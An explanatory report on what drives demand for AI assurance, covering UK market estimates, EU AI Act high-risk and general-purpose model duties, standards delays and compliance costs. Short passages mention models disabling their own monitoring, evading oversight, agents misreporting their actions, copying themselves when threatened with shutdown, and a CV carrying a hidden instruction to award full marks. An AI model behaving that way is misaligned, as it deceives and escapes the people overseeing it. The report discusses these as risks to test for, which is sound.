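# Regulation, liability, insurance and procurement as sources of demand for AI assurance

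## What is AI assurance, and who pays for it?

AI assurance is work that gives outsiders, such as customers, regulators, insurers and members of the public, grounds to rely on claims about an AI system. Most of the claims concern accuracy, fairness, security or compliance with a law, and a few concern whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. Providers test systems, document how companies built them, check companies against standards and issue certificates. Some work for the company that built the system, and others sell it their services. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, also counts independent researchers as providers.

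Similar trades grew up long ago around company accounts and, more recently, cyber security. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, values Britain's cyber-security assurance market at nearly £4 billion. Ministers hope the market for AI assurance will be larger. Companies usually buy assurance because a law requires it, they fear a lawsuit, an insurer wants evidence or a customer has written it into a contract. The evidence that regulators, courts, insurers and customers will accept largely determines whether any of the money reaches research on making AI systems pursue intended goals, or goes only to paperwork and product tests.

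### The main kinds of work

Firms that sell AI assurance do not agree on what the term covers, as they told the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of UK regulators, in interviews reported in *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). Readers therefore need a few definitions before any figures make sense.

An evaluation measures what a model or system does or can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates the most capable models before their developers release them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

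An audit is a systematic check by a qualified party of whether an organisation or system meets a stated standard or its own claims. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes one sold by the British Standards Institution, whose staff examine a client's algorithms, models and datasets, and measure bias using the international standard ISO/IEC 24027. An audit can include evaluations, but it also supplies the standard needed to decide whether their results are good enough.

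Process certification attests that an organisation follows a management procedure. The usual example is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A company that holds one has shown an outside assessor how it runs its AI work and handles the risks. The certificate does not cover how any of its models behaves. (DSIT's roadmap attaches the same phrase to something else, a quality mark for the method an assurer uses, such as its procedure for bias audits.)

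Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals and how to detect when they do not. In one common kind of experiment, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then test ways of discovering it. An alignment evaluation is narrower. It tests a particular model for unintended goals, deception or resistance to oversight, using methods that research has already produced.

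These kinds of work fall on a scale of six levels.

| Level | Work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents | A written account of a system's purpose, training data and known limits |
| 2 | Process certification | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| 3 | Tests of deployed products for bias, accuracy or security | A comparison of how often hiring software shortlists men and women |
| 4 | Tests of models for dangerous capabilities | A measurement of how much a model could help a novice build a biological weapon |
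| 5 | Alignment evaluations | A simulated task in which a model has the chance to disable its own monitoring |
| 6 | Alignment research | Experiments on training methods that make such behaviour rarer |

The order reflects how closely the work addresses the question of intended goals, not its difficulty or social worth. A rejected job applicant, for example, has more to gain from a good bias test than from most alignment papers. Work higher in the order also has fewer possible buyers. Almost any company that sells or uses AI can buy documents, certificates and product tests, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment mainly concern the few developers of general-purpose models.

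The benefits of research at level 6 are also more widely shared than those of everything below it. A certificate benefits the company named on it, while a better method for detecting deception benefits every developer that reads the paper, including the funder's competitors. A company acting on commercial motives alone will therefore tend to fund less of this research than the world could use.

### How a duty turns into paid work

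Derived demand is demand for one thing that arises from demand for another, as when builders buy bricks because people want houses. DSIT applies a simple version of this idea to AI assurance and expects spending on assurance to rise as AI use grows. That is probably right as a broad tendency, but using AI does not in itself oblige anyone to pay for a test. AI users must also stand to lose something if they lack the evidence a test would provide.

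Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain wants to license it. The EU's AI Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, so once the Act's duties for such systems apply, the vendor must show that its product meets the requirements before selling it in the EU. A rejected applicant might also sue for discrimination. The vendor's insurer may ask about testing before quoting a premium, and the supermarket's purchasing department may refuse to sign without a certificate. Each of these puts a duty or a risk on the vendor, and each calls for different evidence. The regulator may accept a technical file, the court a set of bias statistics, and the purchasing department a certificate it can keep on record.

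The vendor pays its own engineers, and perhaps a consultancy, to write the technical file. It pays a certification body to audit the vendor against ISO/IEC 42001, and the certification body pays an accreditation service to vouch for its competence. The vendor also pays a testing firm to compare the scores its software gives to men and women, or to applicants of different ethnic groups. The supermarket pays part of the cost through its licence fee. Where a law makes the employer responsible for an audit, as New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools does, the supermarket may have to hire an auditor itself.

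The vendor stops buying once the evidence satisfies whoever asked for it. If the supermarket accepts a management certificate, that contract gives the vendor no reason to commission a bias test. No one in this chain has reason to ask whether the underlying language model, which the vendor may rent from a large developer, has goals that its developer did not intend. Vendors will therefore pay for a particular test if a modest contract clause names it, while a strict law with heavy fines can lead them to pay only for a great many documents.

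The party being examined also usually pays the examiner, as in financial auditing, which gives the examiner a reason to please its client. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups raised a related concern, saying they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

Compliance demand is the part of this spending that would disappear without the legal duty, the liability risk, the insurer's condition or the buyer's requirement. It is hard to observe because the same test may also serve the vendor's own interest in accurate rankings, since bad rankings lose customers. None of the available market figures separates compliance demand from what vendors would spend anyway.

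### How large the market is

The most detailed figures come from Britain. Frontier Economics, a consultancy hired by DSIT, estimated that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK, with 12,572 staff and £1.01 billion in gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce less the cost of what they buy from others, so it is smaller than their turnover. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, lists the consultancy's contract at £159,725 for about four months' work.

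Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are what DSIT calls in-house adopters. The specialists account for about £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the total, and most of them are small. DSIT plausibly suggests that developers are the largest group because they can already see inside the systems, while outside assurers often cannot. The 2025 roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. Its foreword repeats the figure of 524 companies, but its introduction attributes an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" to the same study without explaining the difference.

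These firms mostly sell services at the lower end of the scale. DSIT sorts their products into two groups, with consulting, training and procedural help in one and technical tools for assessing AI systems in the other. The providers that the DRCF interviewed described a similar mix of governance reviews, technical checks and assessments of accuracy, bias and legal compliance. Larger providers tended to offer a full technical audit, while smaller ones tended to offer a more hands-off audit of governance. Neither source breaks revenue down by type of work, so the share that comes from testing models for dangerous capabilities or alignment is unknown. DSIT also left non-profit and academic organisations, some of which do this testing, out of its totals because they do not sell commercial services.

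Two projections for the size of the UK's AI assurance market in 2035 differ by a factor of nearly three because they rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion if the market keeps growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, even with many of the present barriers still in place. That is growth of about 18% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024. The foreword to the 2025 roadmap gives a figure of £18.8 billion, on condition that the UK overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. Reaching it would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, and the roadmap does not set out a method for the projection.

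Ministers have blurred the distinction. The foreword to the 2024 study makes the lower figure depend on government action, although the study itself treats it as what happens anyway. The roadmap's foreword gives the higher figure as "over" £18.8 billion, while the ministerial statement of the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), gives it as "as much as" £18.8 billion. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) puts the gross value added of the country's entire AI sector, more than 5,800 companies, at £11.8 billion. The higher projection would therefore make the AI assurance market in 2035 about one and a half times the size of the whole AI sector in 2024.

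The Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* announced an estimate by analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that assurance could bring the UK more than £18 billion a year by 2030. That is nearly the same amount as in the roadmap's estimate, but five years sooner, which adds to the confusion. The analysts also put the world market at $276 billion by 2030. They counted "AI assurance technologies", a category much broader than audits and certificates that includes tools for alignment, security, auditing, authentication and risk management. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November 2026, give the roadmap's figure as nearly £20 billion by 2030, and seem to have combined the two estimates.

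At the other extreme, the research and advisory firm Gartner forecasts in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) that worldwide spending on these platforms will be $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. The platforms are software that keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems, enforces its policies while the systems run, and collects evidence for auditors. On the scale, they mostly produce documents and support certification, with some monitoring of deployed products. Gartner attributes the growth to regulation, which it expects to cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030. Gartner also sells advice to the buyers of these platforms.

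The forecasts for 2030 run from about $1 billion to $276 billion, and Gartner's global figure for 2026 is smaller than DSIT's figure for Britain alone in 2024, so the figures must measure different things. Gartner's is the narrowest and easiest to interpret, and it excludes research. DSIT's £1.01 billion is the best available estimate of a national industry, though much of that industry consists of AI developers. The larger figures describe what might happen if many things went well.

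### Why clients buy

In 2024, the DRCF's member regulators interviewed assurance providers about why customers came to them, and many named reputation as the main reason. Providers also reported a shift towards legal drivers, specifically the EU's AI Act and New York's rules on bias in hiring software. They were prioritising these foreign laws and said they could not yet offer assurance against British regimes such as the one for online safety. The interviews record what providers believe about their customers' motives. The study for DSIT similarly found that most users of assurance were trying to protect their reputations.

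Concern for reputation is a weak guide to what assurance work gets done, because nobody has to define what would be sufficient. The 35 people in DSIT's focus groups judged whether to trust a technology by brand familiarity, word of mouth and certification marks, and did not always want to know more about the assurance behind them. A company that buys assurance to reassure people like these will reasonably choose a certification mark. Law can be more specific about the work required, but only if it comes with technical standards. Several providers told the DRCF that assurance becomes a box-ticking exercise when standards aren't backed by enforceable rules, and that enforcers have no baseline to enforce unless the rules come with standards.

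By September 2026 the trade association techUK was describing a broader set of buyers. Its *One year on* (2026) lists investors who want assurance evidence before they commit money, insurers who consider it in coverage decisions, and procurement teams who treat AI governance as a contractual requirement. The piece is an announcement for an industry event and gives no figures for these groups, so it is better evidence that sellers see these sources of demand than that the demand is large.

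### Why demand falls short

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026, is less cheerful. It finds that demand for independent assurance does not reflect its value. Regulation, liability and market expectations are what drive companies to buy, and at present they do not drive enough of them. (Insurance, in its view, may help later but needs a more developed assurance industry first.)

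In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt gives the organisation's reasons. Regulators have not made clear what they expect. Many companies do not know what independent assurance could do for them, or do not appreciate the risks of newer systems. Others worry about exposing proprietary technology to an outsider. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, adds from the same report that model developers already employ their own testing teams and may see little need to pay for another. Wahl works for Armilla, a company that sells AI liability insurance and took part in the workshop behind the report, so he also has a commercial reason to favour outside assurance.

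In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), which many industries used before AI arrived. Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%), in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. A company is unlikely to write a test into a contract if its managers have never heard of it.

Pratt also reports a poll that Partnership on AI took at a workshop of assurance specialists in Glasgow, where 52% of those attending named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, through public registers of AI uses and the reporting of incidents. People who work in assurance have an interest in laws that require it, so the poll is weak evidence about whether such laws would be worth their cost. Assurers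 at the event gave more useful evidence when they said that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, although systems and their uses keep changing after release. One would expect this if clients buy evidence in order to launch a product or sign a contract, and lose interest afterwards.

DSIT's study puts the gap between the UK market's turnover and possible spending at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, so its size is very uncertain. There may be no real gap if companies decline to buy assurance because it is not worth the price to anyone. DSIT concedes that the quality of the services on sale is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. Partnership on AI expects demand to grow as quality improves. But companies may also decline to buy worthwhile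 assurance because others bear the harm, as in the hiring example, where most of it falls on the rejected applicant. Frontier Economics lists four barriers that hold the market down: benefits that go to third parties, poor information, uncertainty about the AI market and failures of coordination. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) cites earlier research in which market forces may be a strong incentive for better assurance, but they can only reward quality that buyers are able to recognise, which buyers of AI assurance mostly cannot yet do.

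The British government has responded mainly by trying to improve the supply of assurance. In its roadmap, it considered certifying assurers' methods and accrediting their firms, but judged the market too immature for either to deliver its full benefits. It chose to start by building a profession, with a code of ethics and a skills framework. A year later, techUK still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and of a professional body among the sector's problems.

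The roadmap describes market incentives to invest in new assurance methods as "currently weak". DSIT therefore promised £11 million of public money, about 1% of the industry's annual value added, for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop ways of finding and addressing the risks of highly capable systems. The first round was due to open in spring 2026, and in September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

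## What do the EU's rules for high-risk AI make companies buy?

The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems much as older European laws treat toys and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must check that the system meets a list of requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and give it a CE mark. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

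None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for products, so companies are still preparing for them. The number of companies affected is uncertain. In a November 2025 document, European Commission staff assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk. They put the number of companies at 7,425 at most, assuming that a third of the EU businesses using AI also develop it and that a tenth of those developers work in high-risk fields. That may be too low, because *Risky Business Safe Bets*, an appliedAI Institute study of AI start-ups, found a high-risk share well above the Commission's original assumption.

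### The duties and the work they create

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. The provider's main duties are in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17. The table places the work these duties create on the six-level scale.

| Article | Duty | Work for the provider | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Listing foreseeable harms, reducing them and testing the result | 1 and 3 |
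| 10 | Data governance | Checking training and test data for errors, gaps and bias | 3 |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Writing a file on the system's design, data, tests and limits | 1 |
| 12 | Logging | Building automatic records of what the system does | 1 |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Writing instructions, including known limits and accuracy | 1 |
| 14 | Human oversight | Designing and testing controls that let a person override or stop the system | 3 |
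| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measuring errors and trying attacks | 3 |
| 17 | Quality management | Writing and following procedures for all of the above | 2 |

The risk-management duty lasts as long as the product does. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use and from misuse it can reasonably foresee, and must update the analysis as evidence comes in from customers. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds that it fixed beforehand. Fixing the threshold beforehand is good practice, because a company that waits for the results can always choose one that the system passes, but the provider still sets the threshold itself.

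Article 15 similarly requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but sets no minimum. Article 14 requires controls that let a person understand the system's output and overrule it, but does not require providers to test whether people using those controls catch mistakes. A cautious provider might run such a test with real users, while another might only add an override button and describe it in the technical file.

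The duty to look for bias is more definite. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. That usually means comparing results between groups, which may require data on ethnicity or health that EU privacy law protects. These providers already had permission to use such data, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that moved the deadlines, extends it to providers of other AI systems and to deployers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the wider permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Only providers of high-risk systems have that duty, so the amendment makes bias tests legally easier for the others without creating much demand for them.

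Article 17 requires a quality management system that covers these tasks, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk, incident reports and staff responsibilities. Process certification covers the same kind of work, although the Act doesn't require a certificate. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will already have done part of the work, but the certificate has no special status under the Act.

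### Who checks the provider's work

Most providers of high-risk AI check their own systems for compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure they follow. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, then checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also verifies that it designed the AI system, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes. No outsider has to see the documentation before the AI system goes on sale, though national authorities can demand it later.

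The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the purpose. This assessment is the closest the high-risk rules come to an independent technical audit. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and to monitor the management system afterwards. If the notified body finds the provider's tests inadequate, it can run its own, and as a last resort it can get access to the trained model.

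Very few of the listed uses require assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only point 1, biometrics, can involve a notified body. A provider of face-recognition software may choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. For police, immigration and asylum uses, a public authority takes the notified body's place. AI in products follows the procedure for the product, so if a medical device already needs a notified body, that body will examine its AI too.

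The Act's recitals justify self-assessment on the ground that professional certifiers know product safety, whereas the listed uses pose different risks. An expert in testing pressure valves, for example, may know little about discrimination in hiring. The recitals present the arrangement as suited to an initial phase, and the Commission has the power to bring in notified bodies for the other listed uses later. Self-assessment also avoids sending several thousand extra clients to notified bodies, whose capacity respondents to a 2025 Commission consultation already named as a difficulty.

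The choice between internal control and outside assessment matters more to the assurance industry than almost anything else in the Act. If outside assessment were compulsory for every listed use, each provider would need an assessor before launch. Under internal control, providers spend most of the money on their own engineers and lawyers, and outside firms can sell only what providers decide they can't do alone.

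### Standards, and why they are late

Requirements as loose as "appropriate" accuracy leave a provider unsure how much work is enough. Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are meant to settle this. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, but without the presumption they must supply all the evidence themselves.

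To estimate how much companies' costs would rise without standards, Commission staff surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. They received 44 replies, some of them incomplete. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without standards, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% a rise of 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The staff reported an average increase of 34%, which can be reproduced only by taking the middle of each range and counting those who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives about 57%. Both averages rest on a handful of companies, but it is believable that costs would be higher without standards.

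CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. By then the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 in development. But the published ones include documents on environmental sustainability and the competence of AI ethicists, which don't give a provider a presumption of conformity.

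EN 18286 covers quality management, including governance, documentation and control of a product's life cycle. It gives providers legal certainty about Article 17 but doesn't specify how accurate or unbiased a product must be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates its effect in announcing in July that "this standard changes everything". The standard also took legal effect later than the announcement. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October, after the Commission had cited it.

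A similar three-month gap would shorten the time providers have to apply the remaining standards. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the draft on cybersecurity both went out to national members for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard. The logging standard reached the comment stage about fifteen months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* now gives 30 May 2027 for its publication. If the Commission again takes three months to cite it, providers will have about three months to apply it before the December deadline.

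To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on drafts that members had approved at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary, and says the committee will deal with members' comments in the next version. Companies may therefore build their procedures around a first edition with known faults and pay again when the second appears. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open. Her request matters for assurance demand because the people who draft these standards will in effect decide which tests thousands of companies pay for.

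Until the relevant standards exist, a biometrics provider can't use them to qualify for internal control, so the delay in standards creates work for notified bodies that they wouldn't otherwise have. But many EU states were also late in naming the authorities that designate notified bodies. Commission staff warned that this could hold products back or force companies to look for an assessor in another country.

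### Deployers' assessments and fines

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the national authority. The assessment is a document, at level 1 of the scale, and deployers can take much of it from the provider's instructions.

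Only some organisations that use high-risk AI must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A city council that screens job applicants with AI must do one, but a supermarket chain using the same software need not. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, overstates the duty by writing as if it covered every high-risk system. Mills is more convincing in noting that the work closely resembles the impact assessments EU privacy law already requires. Organisations with good privacy procedures can reuse a large part of them.

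Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, the limits are €35 million or 7%. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for breaking the high-risk rules. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, and the 2026 amendments extended special caps to larger firms with fewer than 750 staff.

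### What a CV-screening vendor would pay for

Suppose that the vendor whose software ranks applicants for a supermarket chain has 30 staff and an annual turnover of €5 million. Recruitment is one of the listed uses. The Act lets a provider out of the high-risk category if its system does only a narrow procedural task, but never if the system profiles people, and scoring applicants is profiling. (In less obvious cases companies can consult the Commission's draft guidelines, which Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes.)

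The vendor's staff would start with the risk file. They might note that the software could disadvantage women by marking down people with career breaks, and decide how large a gap in scores they will tolerate. They would then look for the same pattern in the past hiring decisions used to train the software, and compare its scores for men and women and for different ethnic groups. Before using real data on ethnicity, they would have to consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would do. Engineers would measure how often the software ranks candidates wrongly and try to fool it, for example with a CV containing a hidden instruction to award full marks. They would also build the logs, and a screen where a recruiter can see the reasons for a score and change the score.

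The vendor must also write the technical file, the instructions for employers and the management procedures, sign the declaration of conformity and register the product in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents. The vendor does not need a notified body at any stage.

Estimates of the total cost differ by up to a factor of seven. *Real EU AI Act Compliance Cost for a 5-Person Startup* (Jori, 2026) puts the first year at €50,000 to €80,000 or more for a high-risk system such as hiring software. That includes a third-party conformity assessment, which a hiring vendor does not need. Standard Intelligence's *Total cost estimates* puts the first year at about €350,000 for a small organisation with one high-risk system, with staff accounting for over half. For a large organisation with 25 systems, it estimates €2.88 million. That is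 about €115,000 per system, presumably lower because the systems share staff and procedures. Both estimates come from vendors of compliance services rather than from the accounts of companies that have paid for compliance.

The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry group, that put the cost at €300,000 a year. More than €200,000 of that is for certification and €100,000 is for staff. The Act does not require the vendor to buy a certificate, so on these figures its unavoidable costs would be nearer €100,000. Mills reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system but does not name the document. Mills also applies the estimate to products that already fall under safety and quality-management rules, which hiring software does not.

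Much of the disagreement, which dates back to the Act's beginnings, depends on whether the company already has a quality management system. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission put the maximum cost at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It left out quality management because, as officials explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), most companies making AI systems already had it. That assumption is more likely to hold for a maker of medical devices than for a software firm with 30 staff. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, calculated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up such a system and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

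Commission staff conceded in 2025 that no reliable calculation of compliance costs existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply. The vendor in this example could plausibly spend between €50,000 and €350,000 in the first year, mostly on salaries. A cost near the upper end is more likely if the vendor has no formal procedures.

The fine is small by comparison. Because the vendor is a small company, its fine for breaching the high-risk rules is capped at 3 per cent of turnover, which is €150,000 on a turnover of €5 million. If compliance costs €350,000, an owner who considered only fines would save money by ignoring the law. But authorities can also order a product off the market, and customers may refuse to buy it. Mills reports that software contracts increasingly include warranties of compliance with the Act, but gives no figures. Among small vendors, the risk of losing sales probably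 creates more demand than the fine does.

### How the delay changed demand

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Commission's main reasons were the missing standards and national authorities. In its consultation, companies developing AI most often named the lack of standards and guidance as the main obstacle.

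The Commission first wanted the rules to start once standards or other guidance were available, with a final date as a backstop, but the law sets fixed dates instead. The law firm Cooley's table of deadlines gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a delay of twelve months. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. If the remaining standards are delayed again, the dates will not change unless the EU passes another amendment.

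Postponement also reduces the amount of work, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start. These have to comply only if their provider later makes a significant change to their design, or by August 2030 if public authorities are to use them. The CV-screening vendor therefore has sixteen more months to launch its product under this exemption. The exemption won't last long if the vendor regularly redesigns its software, but a vendor with a stable product might avoid the rules for years.

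Other amendments permanently remove some demand. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which follows the separate machinery law instead. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, if its failure would not endanger anyone. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized get simpler documentation, which Commission staff valued at about €2,000 per high-risk system. But the EU's legislators rejected one proposed cut, so providers that judge their own listed system not to be high-risk must still register it.

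Commission staff estimate that aligning the rules with the standards would save €68 million to €204 million a year. They applied their 34% increase to the 2021 estimate of total compliance costs, which was €100 million to €500 million a year plus about €100 million for verification. Both inputs are weak, so the result is too. Any saving for business would be lost income for consultants, testers and compliance staff. Even the total compliance costs of €200 million to €600 million a year would be a modest market for the EU, given that DSIT values Britain's AI assurance industry alone at about £1 billion.

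There are no public figures yet on what companies have spent since the delay. Consumer groups and some standards bodies warned beforehand that a delay would discourage investment in compliance, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. Law firms, which earn fees from compliance work, are telling clients to carry on, and Cooley's advice is "Do not stand down on compliance planning." The appliedAI Institute found that compliance costs did not yet show up in start-ups' funding, which suggests that investors were giving them little weight, but the finding doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Most likely, companies with large customers in regulated fields have continued their compliance work while many smaller ones are waiting for the standards.

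### How far up the scale the rules reach

The high-risk rules support levels 1 and 2 more firmly than level 3, which consists of testing products for bias, accuracy and security. Every provider must produce the documents and set up the management system, and the one harmonised standard in force sets out how to build that system. Providers must also test their products, but they choose their own thresholds and usually assess their own products. More technical standards could change that by specifying what to measure and how.

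Articles 9 to 15 do not require companies to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon (level 4) or has goals that its developer did not intend (level 5). A hiring vendor that rents its language model probably could not run a thorough alignment evaluation anyway. The Act sets out separate duties for the developers of such models in another chapter.

The rules might reach level 5 in one way, because providers have to consider reasonably foreseeable risks and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. For example, hiring software might become an agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and reports to a recruiter. A provider that knew such agents sometimes misreport their actions could hardly call the risk unforeseeable, and might have to test for it. An alignment evaluation would then be an ordinary product test, and a standard on risk management could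 make it routine. This would still not fund alignment research at level 6, because a provider can comply by limiting what the agent may do or by putting a person in charge of each decision, and neither requires learning how to train a more honest model.

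## What must the largest models be tested for under EU law?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for risks to society. Under the official code of practice, they should also consider, for every such model, whether people could lose control of it. This comes closer to requiring alignment evaluations than anything in the Act's high-risk rules. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the company that develops the model, whatever its customers build with it. They took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for these models, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

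### Which models the rules cover

According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 1848's copy of a Commission announcement, lists the basic duties that Article 53 sets for these models. Providers must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties are all at level 1 of the scale, which covers documents.

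Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced in the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Commission expects only a "small number of providers" to be affected, so the market for assuring these models has few buyers, however strict the rules are.

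The EU AI Act requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including by adversarial testing (red teaming). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act leaves out most of what an engineer would need to know, such as which risks to test for and how thoroughly. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to fill this gap. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models.

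Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. But under the EU AI Act, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying. A company that refuses to sign can therefore argue for different tests, but it is still legally required to test.

### The four named risks

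Signatories must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers. The Code mostly lets signatories choose the tests, so the tests in this table are only typical examples.

| Risk | Concern | Example of a test | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model makes an attack or accident easier or more damaging | Comparing how well novices plan laboratory work with and without the model | 4 |
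| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A simulated task in which the model has a chance to evade oversight | 4 and 5 |
| Cyber offence | A model enables large, sophisticated cyber-attacks | Counting how many practice networks the model can break into | 4 |
| Harmful manipulation | A model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people | Measuring how far conversations with the model change people's views | 4 |

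They must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination and concentration of power.

Loss of control is the risk that matters most for alignment. Samwald and colleagues trace it to causes such as misalignment with human intent, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Their list of possible sources of systemic risk covers both what a model can do (capabilities), such as copying itself to another computer, and what it tends to do (propensities), such as copying itself when threatened with shutdown.

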